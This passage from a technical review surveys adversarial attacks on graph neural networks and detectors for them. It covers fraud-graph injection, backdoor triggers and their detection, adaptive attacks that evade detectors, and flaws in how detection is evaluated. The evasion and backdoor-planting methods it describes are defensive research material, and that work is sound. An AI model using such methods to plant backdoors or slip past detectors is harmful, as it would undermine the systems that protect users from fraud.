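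A defender can check every assumption on legitimate data except the fourth, which depends on what the attacker does and fails if the attacker's neighbourhood looks enough like a legitimate one. The theorem is also little guide to error rates, because average scores can be far apart even when many individual scores overlap. Bayram and Cordy derive limits on the error rates, but they use variances 8,300 times the measured value for Ethereum and 237,000 times for Reddit, so the limits may exceed 100%. The experiments are better evidence of how many nodes the detector would catch.

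### Four simulated attacks

Bayram and Cordy tested CB-RBM on a graph of about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, where the fraud is phishing, and a graph of about 11,000 Reddit users, where banned users count as suspicious. They simulated four attacks on each graph. The third was a Sybil attack, in which the attacker controls a group of linked fake accounts.

| Attack | Attributes of the new node | Context of the new node | AUROC, Ethereum | AUROC, Reddit |
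|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | Fraudulent | Random numbers | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Feature camouflage | Legitimate | Random numbers | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Sybil | Fraudulent | Includes 50 fake accounts with nearly legitimate attributes | Above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Relation camouflage | Fraudulent | Includes the ten best-connected legitimate accounts | 0.976 | 0.973 |

All the AUROCs exceed the 0.96 stated in the abstract. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, the detector caught 97% of the relation-camouflage nodes on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit.

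The first two attacks are easier to detect than they may seem, because their contexts are random numbers rather than averages of actual neighbours and so need not resemble a real neighbourhood. On Reddit, a plain cosine between attributes and context, with the sign correction but no learning, also caught every node from these two attacks. On Ethereum it caught only about a fifth, so the trained model does help there.

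Another experiment tested the effects of attributes and context separately. On Ethereum, the detector flagged legitimate attributes with a random context as reliably as fraudulent ones. When fraudulent attributes came with a legitimate context, it flagged them only slightly more often than ordinary accounts. On Reddit, it still caught a fair proportion of such nodes. Bayram and Cordy conclude that CB-RBM mainly detects a missing legitimate neighbourhood rather than suspicious attributes.

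This matters for real fraud because established fraudulent accounts have real neighbours. When Bayram and Cordy gave the attack nodes the contexts that fraudulent accounts naturally have, the detector caught 66% of them on Ethereum but only 11% on Reddit, again with about 5% false alarms. Banned Reddit users fit in with their surroundings about as well as other users. The high scores in the table therefore apply to new accounts that have not yet become part of the network.

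The same limit shows up in YelpChi, a graph of online reviews where coordinated fake reviews fit their context slightly better than genuine ones do. CB-RBM's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.79 on three of the four attacks and 0.98 on the fourth, relation camouflage. GraphSAGE, a GNN trained on labelled fraud, did better overall.

How CB-RBM compares with other detectors depends on how many labels they have. XGBGraph, a supervised method, had 932 labelled fraudulent wallets on Ethereum. It scored between 0.989 and 0.999 on the four attacks, which is at least as good as CB-RBM overall. With only 166 labelled accounts on Reddit, it scored between 0.59 and 0.64.

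CB-RBM uses no examples of fraud, but in these experiments it trained only on accounts that the datasets label as benign. A real pool of unreported accounts would contain some undetected fraud. With 10% fraud in the training pool, the share of relation-camouflage nodes that CB-RBM caught on Ethereum fell from 80.5% to 39%. The other three attacks remained easy to detect, and false alarms did not rise above 5%.

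### False alarms as the graph changes

Legitimate behaviour changes over time, so a detector trained on old data may flag people only because they behave in new ways. CB-RBM should be less vulnerable to this, because a trend that affects a whole community changes a node's attributes and its context together.

To test this, Bayram and Cordy let all attributes drift gradually over 20 steps and kept the trained model and threshold fixed. The false positive rate rose from the intended 5% to only 5.2% on Ethereum and 8.4% on Reddit. Without the context, the same kind of model wrongly flagged 99.8% of legitimate accounts on Ethereum and 89.4% on Reddit. XGBGraph's false positive rate reached 17.8% on Ethereum.

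They also trained CB-RBM on Ethereum data up to the end of 2017 and ran it on data from 2018. The false positive rate fell to 3.1%, and the detector caught every isolated injection. GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, caught 84% to 89% of phishing wallets. But CB-RBM's task was probably much easier, because it looked for phishing wallets with an artificial context, while GAT had to find them in their original places in the graph. The false positive rates are therefore more useful than the detection rates.

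New links raise the false positive rate more than changing attributes do. When the number of links grew by 10%, on top of the attribute drift, the rate rose to about 13% on both graphs. With 50% more links, it was 37% on Ethereum and 35% on Reddit. Recalculating the threshold from current accounts brought the false positive rate back to 5% without retraining or fraud labels. With the new threshold, the detector caught 91% of isolated injections on the Reddit graph with 50% more links. CB-RBM would therefore need regular recalibration on a fast-growing network.

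A second theorem bounds how far the average score can move under gradual drift, but the bound is very loose. Over 20 steps on Ethereum, it allows a change of about 29,000, while the measured change was 55. With the same constants, the theorem guarantees that the legitimate average stays on the correct side of a midpoint threshold for less than one step. The scores were stable in the experiments because of how attributes and context happened to change, which the theorem doesn't predict.

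### Attackers with access to the detector

Bayram and Cordy also ran a white-box stress test, in which the attacker could use the detector's gradients. The attack started from real fraudulent accounts and could change every number in their attributes and contexts by up to a fixed limit.

On Ethereum, CB-RBM's AUROC fell from 0.90 at a limit of 0.01 to 0.66 at 0.5. On Reddit, it fell to 0.42 at a limit of 0.1 and to 0.07 at 0.5. An AUROC of 0.07 means the detector almost always rated fraudulent accounts as more normal than legitimate ones.

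The test is harsher than a real attack because it changes the context directly, whereas a real attacker can change it only by choosing different neighbours or creating more accounts. It also assumes full access to the model, which most fraudsters don't have. Still, CB-RBM did badly enough on Reddit that it would need a second defence wherever an attacker might obtain the model. Bayram and Cordy recommend using CB-RBM as a first check that takes little compute, combined with a detector trained on such attacks or a method with certified guarantees.

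The study leaves out poisoning attacks such as Metattack, as well as backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden pattern appears. The test with fraud in the training pool only partly covers these attacks, because the fraudulent accounts were ordinary ones that nobody had removed. An attacker who designed training data to mislead CB-RBM could do more damage with fewer accounts.

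## How can whole graphs and training data be screened?

CB-RBM scores accounts inside one large network. When each input is a separate graph, such as a molecule, the task is closer to checking images. Image detectors are hard to use on a single network because the inputs depend on each other and clean examples are lacking. Both problems matter less with separate graphs, because altering one molecule leaves the others unchanged and a defender can often collect molecules that nobody has tampered with.

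### Turning links into nodes

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection on Graph Structured Data*, present what they believe is the first detector of adversarial inputs for graph classification. The detector examines redrawn versions of each graph, called subgraph networks, which Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2019) build in three steps in *Subgraph Networks with Application to Structural Feature Space Expansion*.

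1. Make a new node for every link in the original graph.
2. Join two of the new nodes if their links meet at the same original node. This gives the first-order subgraph network.
3. Do the same to the first-order network to get the second-order one.

A node with $d$ links contributes one link to the first-order network for every pair of its links, so that network has $\sum_i d_i(d_i-1)/2$ links. Small changes can therefore grow with each step. For example, if a molecule is a ring of six atoms and an attacker adds a bond between two opposite atoms, the molecule goes from six links to seven, while its first-order network goes from six to ten.

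| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 6 nodes, 6 links | 6 nodes, 7 links |
| First-order network | 6 nodes, 6 links | 7 nodes, 10 links |
| Second-order network | 6 nodes, 6 links | 10 nodes, 20 links |

One extra link in the original becomes 14 extra links in the second-order network. Other changes leave fewer traces. For example, if an attacker swaps the ends of two links without changing how many links each node has, the first-order network stays the same size.

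Xuan and colleagues describe each network by 11 measures, including the numbers of nodes and links, the share of nodes with a single link, the average clustering coefficient and several measures of how central the nodes are. The original and the two subgraph networks together give 33 numbers, from which an ordinary classifier can learn. In graph classification tests without attacks, using all three networks instead of only the original improved results on all seven datasets, by 0.7% to 7%.

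In *Adversarial Detection on Graph Structured Data*, Chen and colleagues use subgraph networks to detect adversarial graphs. They tested their detector on five real-world datasets with three kinds of attack, and report that subgraph networks made adversarial graphs easier to tell from clean ones. They also built a joint detector for more complicated and unknown attacks.

The method suits small graphs best, because a single account with 1,000 links would add 499,500 links to the first-order network. In the ring example, the attack made the graph bigger, so some of the method's success may come from the detector learning to flag large graphs without recognising anything else about the attack.

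### Detectors that depend on graph size

In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) tested how much graph-level anomaly detectors depend on graph size. These detectors learn from normal graphs alone and flag graphs that look unusual. Researchers usually test them on existing classification datasets, treating one class as normal and the other as anomalous. If the two classes differ in size, a detector can score well just by measuring size. On AIDS, a chemical dataset, a simple method using only the number of nodes, the number of links and the density reached an AUROC of 98.7 out of 100.

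Lu and Yan therefore made anomalies that left graph size unchanged. In molecules, they replaced six-atom rings with smaller rings and short chains, or moved rings, while keeping the same atoms and number of bonds. In artificial graphs, they introduced new small patterns or changed how often existing ones appeared. They counted a detector as failing to detect a type of change if its average AUROC was 60 or less.

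Eight detectors were each tested on six types of change, and they failed to detect the change in 81% of the 48 combinations. Yet counting small connected patterns of nodes revealed the changes easily, with AUROCs between 86.4 and 100. For molecules, the detectors failed in 75% of combinations, but this fell to 12.5% when the changes also made the molecules larger.

Differences in graph size also seem to have raised the detectors' scores on the standard datasets. When Lu and Yan compared normal and anomalous graphs of similar size on six of these datasets, the eight detectors' average AUROC fell from 61.1 to 53.8, which removed about two thirds of their advantage over chance. The matched graphs were not a random sample, so some of the fall may have other causes.

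The study also found a problem with how researchers choose which version of a detector to report. Training produces several saved versions, and the code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark with 12 detectors, keeps the one that scores best on the labelled test graphs. A user looking for unknown anomalies has no such labels. Using the last version instead lowered the average AUROC by 5.1 points. When Lu and Yan chose the version on one half of the test graphs and scored it on the other, about half of the gain from choosing with test labels disappeared.

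These results suggest that small adversarial edits will be hard to detect. Adding or removing one bond hardly changes a molecule's size, and moving a bond doesn't change it at all. A detector that misses a missing ring will probably miss a moved bond too. However, Lu and Yan did not test attacks, and some detectors did much better than the rest, including two recent ones, SEGO and GLASS, which detected all six types of change. Anyone who screens molecules should at least compare a trained detector with a simple count of small patterns, which needs no training by gradient descent.

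### Graph foundation models

A graph foundation model is a pretrained model meant to work on many kinds of graph, such as citation, shopping and social networks. It converts every graph into a shared representation and makes its predictions from that. The representation may be numbers computed from the links, summaries of texts, or entries from a fixed list called a codebook.

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, attacked six of these models after training. They first tried to make the models more robust, with little success. For GraphAny, rescaling the representation reduced the share of accuracy lost to an attack from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who knew about the rescaling raised it to 39%.

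Detection worked better. Their density test learns where clean inputs usually lie in the representation space and flags inputs that are far away, using the Mahalanobis distance, which the text detector RDE also uses. The table shows the test's true positive rate for three models at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Model | Effective dimension | AUROC | True positive rate | AUROC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
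| GraphAny | 5 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.74 |
| GFT | 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.88 |
| ZeroG | 73 | 0.66 | 8% | 0.92 |

The effective dimension estimates in how many directions clean inputs vary. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because most of the variation lies in one of them. When clean inputs vary in only a few directions, an attack that moves an input in any other direction stands out. ZeroG's clean inputs vary in many directions, so an attacked input can easily look like an unusual clean one.

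The adaptive attacker tried to keep the altered inputs close to the clean ones. On GraphAny, this made the attack harder to detect but also much weaker, cutting the accuracy loss from 37% to 12%. On ZeroG, the test had a higher AUROC against the adaptive attack, but this helps little because an attacker could use the ordinary attack, which the test mostly misses.

The perfect score on GFT is for detecting an attack that changes the model's internal numbers directly, and Kumar and Mishra have no way to produce the same change by editing a graph. The attack on GraphAny is possible in practice, but it changes node attributes, so the results don't show how well a density test would find false links.

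### Backdoors in training data

An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a hidden pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and giving those examples a chosen label. The trained model then predicts that label whenever the trigger appears and otherwise works normally. In fraud detection, for example, attaching a few extra accounts to a transaction could make the model classify it as legitimate.

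When each training example is a whole graph, a defender can look for labels that depend on only a small part of the graph. *XGBD* (2023) trains a GNN on the suspect data, finds the part of each graph that best explains its prediction, and runs the GNN on that part alone. It flags the graph if the GNN's error, or loss, is still very low. A probability of 0.95 for the recorded label gives a loss of $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, while a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. A trigger is usually simple enough for the explanation to capture all of it, whereas the label of a clean graph tends to depend on more features.

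Other methods check graphs once the model is in use. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) looks for a trigger in each input graph and deletes it, and reports low error rates on three datasets. *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024) removes unusual parts of the graph, then takes a vote among the model's predictions on several samples of what remains. This greatly reduced the success of three attacks on six datasets, but voting protects the prediction without identifying the trigger.

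### SimGuard: triggers that look too alike

In a single large graph, an attacker usually attaches small groups of new nodes, called triggers, to the victim nodes. Attack software can design a separate trigger for each victim, but Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the triggers are still unusually similar. In two attacks on Cora, nearly all the trigger nodes had the same attributes. Trigger nodes also tend to have the same number of links.

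Their detector, SimGuard, uses this similarity.

1. Group nodes with nearly identical attributes.
2. Flag a group if its nodes' numbers of links have almost no variance. Ten nodes with three links each have a variance of zero, while genuine papers with similar words usually differ in how many links they have.
3. To catch less uniform triggers, measure each node's average distance from a sample of probably clean nodes, sort the distances and flag everything above the largest gap.
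4. Train a classifier to separate the flagged nodes from the clean ones, so that it can check new graphs quickly.

Liu and colleagues tested SimGuard against four attacks. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, it found all the triggers, and they report that more than 95% of the nodes it flagged were triggers (its precision). In one place, their results give a precision of 10% for PubMed, but this contradicts their summary and is probably a misprint. A simpler method that removes links between dissimilar nodes also found every trigger in one attack on Cora, but its precision was below 1%, so more than 99% of the nodes it flagged were clean.

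With SimGuard, the attacks succeeded on fewer than 10% of the nodes in 23 of 24 combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was the DPGBA attack on the social network Flickr, where 86% of the nodes with a trigger still received the attacker's label. However, SimGuard returned 99.8% of the attacked nodes to the prediction they had before the attack. If both figures are right, the model would have given most of these nodes the attacker's label even without the attack, so the 86% is a poor measure of SimGuard's performance.

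The larger concern is that SimGuard relies on the similarity between triggers made by current attack software. A backdoor doesn't need identical triggers, so better software might avoid this similarity. Liu and colleagues tried attacks adapted to their defence and concluded that the similarity is hard to remove, but others may still find a way.

### PRAETORIAN: triggers that need influence

Every trigger must change the victim's prediction, either through the combined effect of many nodes or through the strong individual effects of a few. PRAETORIAN, the detector that Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) present in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, measures both.

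To find nodes that work together, it hides a node's attributes $x$ and trains a network to guess them from the surrounding nodes. If the guess is $x'$, the score is

$$S_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x,x')\big)^3}$$

Repeated triggers are easy to memorise and therefore easy to guess. The score is 1,000 at a cosine of 0.9 and 8 at a cosine of 0.5.

To measure a node's influence, PRAETORIAN hides its attributes from a trained classifier and checks how much the predictions for its neighbours change:

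$$S_{\text{ext}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\Big[D(p_j\,\|\,\bar p_j)+JS(p_j,\bar p_j)\Big]$$

Here $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are the class probabilities of neighbour $j$ before and after the node is hidden, $n$ is the number of neighbours, and $D$ and $JS$ are the divergences that the detectors of victim nodes use. If a node has one neighbour and hiding the node lowers that neighbour's probability of class A from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 0.47. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.002.

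PRAETORIAN combines the two scores, passes evidence from trigger nodes to the victims attached to them, and sets its threshold at the largest gap between the sorted scores. If the scores don't form two separate groups, it flags nothing.

The two scores catch different attacks. The table shows the share of trigger nodes that each one found on OGBN-Arxiv, a large citation network.

| Attack | $S_{\text{int}}$ alone | $S_{\text{ext}}$ alone | Both |
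|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 83% | 0% | 83% |
| GTA | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| UGBA | 91% | 0% | 91% |
| DPGBA | 87% | 0% | 87% |

Across these four attacks on four datasets, PRAETORIAN found 91% of the trigger nodes and 95% of the victims, with a precision of nearly 99% for both. It did worst against SBA on PubMed, where it found 70% of the trigger nodes. In that case, often only one trigger node was connected to the victim, which left little for $S_{\text{int}}$ to measure.

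Even such good detection does not remove a backdoor. When Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged nodes and retrained the classifier, the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average, so the nodes they missed were enough to keep the backdoor working. They then also trained the classifier not to give the flagged nodes the attacker's label. This reduced the success rate to 0.55%, compared with 85% without a defence, and lowered accuracy on clean nodes by only 0.6 percentage points.

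Yang and colleagues also tested several attacks designed against PRAETORIAN. One added noise to the triggers and spread them over more victims. It could succeed at least 80% of the time only with so many victims or such large triggers that accuracy on clean nodes fell by at least 10%, which a defender might notice.

Another attack used a single trigger node per victim and chose victims that already had the attacker's label, which weakens both scores. In one version of this attack on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the trigger nodes when there were ten victims, but 90% when there were 160, because the pattern was repeated much more often. Even with ten victims, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 18%, but an investigator relying on it would have missed most of the trigger nodes.

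## How far can the reported detection scores be trusted?

Most published detection scores come from tests in which altered items are fairly common and the attacker ignores the detector. Real attacks may be much rarer, and a real attacker may study the detector first. Either difference can make a high-scoring detector much less useful.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a citation network has 5,278 genuine edges, as Cora does, and an attacker adds 10 more. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% finds 9 of the 10 false edges. It also flags about 264 genuine ones, so its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is about 3%. Precision depends heavily on how many false edges there are.

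| False edges added | False edges found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 264 | 3% |
| 50 | 45 | 264 | 15% |
| 264 (5% of the original number) | 238 | 264 | 47% |
| 1,056 (20%) | 950 | 264 | 78% |

If $r$ is the number of adversarial items per clean item, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}/r}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) uses this formula to show that even a detector that catches every attack, with only 1% false positives, is wrong half the time if there is one attack per hundred clean items. In the example with ten false edges, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.17% for half the flags to be right.

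A detector with low precision can still be useful if a person checks its flags. At one minute per edge, an investigator could check all 273 flagged edges in about four and a half hours and would find nine of the ten false ones. Checking the whole graph would take 88 hours. But low precision is a serious problem if the system acts on every flag automatically. In a network of 153,000 legitimate wallets, about the size of CB-RBM's Ethereum graph, a 5% false positive rate would mean blocking 7,650 of them. If there were also 100 injected wallets and the detector caught 97, only about one in 80 blocked wallets would be injected.

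### What AUROC hides

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so it can't show how many false alarms a user will get. It can also hide large differences between detectors. Suppose two detectors rank the same 5,278 genuine and 10 false edges from most to least suspicious.

| Detector | Position of the false edges | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten directly below 264 genuine edges | 0.95 | 0.02 |
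| B | Nine at the very top, one in the middle | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Someone using detector A would check 264 genuine edges before reaching a false one, while the first nine edges on detector B's list are all false. Average precision reflects this difference. It is the mean of the precision values at each position in the ranking where a false edge appears, and it approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where recall is the true positive rate.

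Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the curves behind the AUROC can mislead readers when one class is much rarer than the other. For this reason, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as well as the AUROC. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) lists average precision among the common measures, and work on unusual nodes in graphs uses it too. For example, *Rethinking Feature Alignment in Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports both AUROC and AUPRC for 14 datasets because anomalies are so rare. The main scores for EDoG and LEO, however, are AUROCs.

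Average precision has its own drawback, which is that it depends on the attack rate. Random guessing scores about 0.002 when Cora has 10 false edges but about 0.05 when it has 264. A score therefore means little unless the paper also gives the attack rate.

Another option is the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, such as the 90% used in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023). The false positive rate is 5% for detector A and zero for detector B. Users can multiply it by the number of clean items in their data to estimate how many false alarms they would get.

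Some graph papers do report false positives. *Graph Agent Network* (2023) reports how many adversarial and genuine edges its defence flags on Cora and CiteSeer under Metattack. The defence first flags edges by how much attention the model gives them, then uses two further checks to clear genuine ones. The checks greatly reduced false positives with little effect on the detection rate, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

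### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A detector's error rates also depend on what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out principles for testing defences, mostly with images in mind. It advises researchers to first state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can say what result would disprove a claim of robustness.

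The threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Randomly deleting edges could meet this condition if the defender draws new deletions each time, but keeping the method secret would not.

The researchers then have to try seriously to break their own defence. An attack designed for an undefended model is a poor test, because it may fail only because it doesn't try to get around the defence. Random testing is also inadequate. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

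They also recommend scoring each example against the attack that works best on it. For a detector, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f\big(a(x)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of victims, $a(x)$ is the result of attack $a$ on victim $x$, and $f$ is 1 if the detector catches it and 0 if not. Suppose there are ten victims and two attacks. The detector catches the first attack only on victims 1 to 5 and the second only on victims 6 to 10. Its detection rate is 50% for each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them will always get through, so the score is zero.

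Even a careful adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robustness, since someone may later find a better attack.

### Seven graph defences under adaptive attack

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) applied this standard to graphs. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. They tuned each defence's settings to make it more robust.

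The tests used Cora-ML and CiteSeer and covered evasion and poisoning attacks, both on single nodes and on the whole test set. To compare defences, the researchers summarised each one's accuracy across attack budgets in a single number. For attacks on the whole test set, this number is 0 for a classifier that ignores the edges and 1 for perfect accuracy.

Adaptive attacks lowered the summary scores by 40% on average compared with the non-adaptive attacks that most papers use. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were hardly better.

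Two of the seven defences are the Jaccard filter and the low-rank filter, which score edges the same way as the detectors of added edges. Developing the first working attack took about half an hour for the Jaccard filter and three days for the low-rank filter. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought the low-rank defence's accuracy below 24%.

These results are for classifiers, but they are also evidence against using either filter alone as a detector. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that many defences rely on a property that separates clean from adversarial edges in a single attack, often Nettack, and an attacker who knows the property can avoid it. The strongest attacks on three of the other defences relied unusually heavily on deleting edges, and a detector that scores only existing edges can't detect deletions.

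They also published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. Failing on these graphs shows that a defence is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence that it is. For example, the low-rank defence would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs designed against it.

### Does avoiding detection weaken the attack?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that an attack becomes less effective when it is designed to avoid a good detector. They treat false edges as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the edges of the original graph, and train the small networks in their purifier, GOOD-AT, to recognise them.

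They then tested an attack restricted to edges that the networks don't flag. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

| Edges changed | Ordinary GCN, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, attack that avoids detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% |

In the last column, the purifier removes none of the false edges, so GOOD-AT works like an ordinary GCN, but accuracy is still ten points higher than under the ordinary attack with the same 15% budget. The undetected attack does about as much damage as an ordinary attack that changes 4% to 5% of the edges. To avoid detection, the attacker therefore has to change about three times as many edges for the same damage.

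Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in poisoning attacks. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Cora, 99% of its changes involved nodes with training labels, compared with 19% of ordinary edges. This concentration makes the attack easier to counter. Spreading the changes evenly removed the clue but weakened the attack. When both versions could change 20% of the edges, an ordinary GCN's accuracy was 66.8% under the evenly spread attack and 60.3% under the original.

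Mujkanovic and colleagues' own results also show that an attack designed to get around a defence can harm an ordinary GCN about as much as one designed for the GCN. On their summary scale, a GCN on Cora would score 0.61 if attacks had no effect. A poisoning attack designed for the GCN lowered its score to 0.15, and attacks designed to get around six of the seven defences lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.20. The exception was the attack on the low-rank defence, which defeated that defence but left an ordinary GCN at 0.55.

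Results for other detectors are also mixed. Attacks became much weaker when they had to evade EDoG or the density test on GraphAny, but evading the older tests of degrees, clustering and homophily barely weakened them. CB-RBM failed badly on Reddit against an attacker with full access.

Evading a detector probably weakens an attack more if the detector measures what makes the change harmful. A degree test doesn't measure this, but a detector trained on harmful edges may recognise more of what they have in common, leaving the attacker with less harmful edges to choose from.

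There is still little evidence that this works in general. Li and colleagues call the trade-off an unproved hypothesis and tested it mainly on Cora and CiteSeer. Both of their adaptive attacks on GOOD-AT are versions of PGD, which also generated the detectors' training examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for training and testing can overstate robustness. GOOD-AT also needs a clean graph for training, which many defenders don't have.

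Even if the trade-off holds, it protects the classifier more than it helps an investigator, as in the test of LLM4RGNN with plausible links.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Attack strength also depends on details of the experiment that papers often treat as minor. Ngo and colleagues compared seven attacks on six graphs, with and without defences, in 453,461 training runs. One of the seven was a deliberately simple baseline that uses node degrees and attributes to choose edges, without a trained model. The table gives the average rank of three attacks against undefended models, where 1 is the most harmful.

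| Attack | Graphs with high homophily | Graphs with low homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| Simple baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack was the strongest of the seven attacks on citation networks but one of the weakest on the Wikipedia graphs. On Squirrel, a single change by Nettack made a GCN misclassify about 2% of the targets, while the best attack reached 70%. A detector that catches Nettack on Squirrel would therefore stop an attack that hardly works there.

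Which attack is strongest also depends on the budget, the number of changes allowed per target. With one change on the citation networks, an attack called PR-BCD came first most often, in 4 of 12 comparisons. With two to five changes, Nettack came first in 36 of 48. Once the researchers added defences, the simple baseline did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests on these networks.

Tuning the model under attack also changed the results. For one combination of attack and model, the misclassification rate differed by about 15% on average between tuned and fixed settings. This affects detection scores too, because some researchers, including those who tested EDoG, count only successful attacks, and which attacks succeed depends on the model.

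The detection scores would also change if different nodes were attacked. Researchers usually follow the Nettack paper and choose 40 nodes to attack, half by how confidently the model classifies them and half at random. Ngo and colleagues also included the nodes with the most connections, and attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of these, even without a defence.

The benchmark measures misclassification, which can be a very misleading guide to how well a defence detects attacks. On the Wikipedia graph Chameleon, a defence called GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack on the edges could then change a prediction, so the misclassification rate was zero. But as a detector, GNNGuard would have had a false positive rate of 100%.

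GNNGuard was also the best defence in the benchmark on citation networks. But in Li and colleagues' results on Cora, poisoning attacks designed for each model left GNNGuard with a summary score of 0.19 and an ordinary GCN with 0.15. The benchmark leaves out attacks built around a particular defence's mechanism, on the assumption that attackers and defenders don't know each other's methods. That assumption may be realistic in some cases, but it makes GNNGuard look much safer than it would be against an attacker who knows how it works.

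### The same few citation graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues note that researchers develop most graph defences using only Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and found that even these two graphs favour different defences. The choice of datasets has hardly widened since then. Mafi and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on Cora, Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* warns that researchers who use the same datasets for years can mistake adaptation to those datasets for progress.

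Studies that name the same dataset don't always use the same graph. Jo and colleagues' version of Cora has 5,278 edges, while Li and colleagues use only its largest connected part, with 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges. Ngo and colleagues list 2,708 papers but 5,069 edges, apparently combining the paper count of the full graph with the edge count of the smaller one. These differences are small, but they make scores from different studies even harder to compare.

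Large graphs are rare in these tests partly because the attacks take too long. On OGBN-Arxiv, which has about 169,000 papers, Ngo and colleagues could fully test only three of the seven attacks within their limit of 120 hours per run. A false positive rate of 1% on its 1.17 million edges would mean about 11,700 false alarms, a problem that wouldn't show up in tests on Cora.

There is also no widely used benchmark for detection. The large benchmarks by Zheng and colleagues and by Ngo and colleagues measure how well classifiers withstand attacks. Jo and colleagues' comparison of twelve edge scorers is closer to a detection benchmark, but it covers only added edges.

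### Attackers who can change any edge

The usual threat model gives the attacker a lot of power. In *AuditVotes* (2025), for example, the attacker knows the whole graph, all the attributes and the classifier, and can add or delete edges between any existing nodes within a budget. This threat model suits a certificate like the one *AuditVotes* provides, because a guarantee against such an attacker also covers anyone who can make only some of the same changes.

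Detection scores measured against a powerful attacker don't necessarily carry over to a weaker one, who may make different changes that are harder to detect. If Li and colleagues are right that more harmful edges stand out more, tests with very powerful attackers could overstate how often a detector would catch weaker ones.

Realistic limits can rule out most of the changes that an unrestricted attacker would consider. Cora has about 3.7 million possible pairs of papers. If the papers were accounts in a social network and the attacker controlled 20 of them, only about 54,000 pairs, or 1.5%, would include one of the attacker's accounts. Mafi and colleagues make a similar point about changes to attributes. They derive the best attack under a simplified model, but it requires the ability to alter every node. For attackers who control only some nodes, they propose a restricted version, which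 they don't claim is optimal.

Some tests also include changes that could never occur. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) found that adding or deleting one edge in a molecule from the MUTAG dataset could change a GNN's prediction, although the resulting graph was not a valid molecule. This shows a weakness in the GNN, but a simple check of the chemical rules might catch the change, so a detector tested on many such cases could score well without being able to recognise a plausible altered molecule.

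### What a sound evaluation would report

A sound evaluation of a graph detector would begin with what the attacker can change and knows, and whether the defender has any clean data. It would then report:

- The number of false alarms and the precision at several realistic attack rates, including very low ones, with a threshold chosen without using the attack labels.
- The AUROC and average precision, along with the attack rate and the unit that the detector flags.
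- Results for deleted edges, changed attributes and injected nodes, or a clear statement that the detector doesn't cover them.
- Results against several different attacks and against attacks designed for the detector, scored by the best attack on each victim.
- The damage that each attack does to an undefended model, so that readers can see whether avoiding detection made it weaker.
- Results on graphs with high and low homophily, and on at least one large graph.
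- The scores of simple baselines, such as counting links or comparing attributes.
- False alarms caused by genuine changes, such as new links in a growing network.
- The number of victims and the uncertainty in the results. Catching 9 of 10 victims gives a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to almost 100%.

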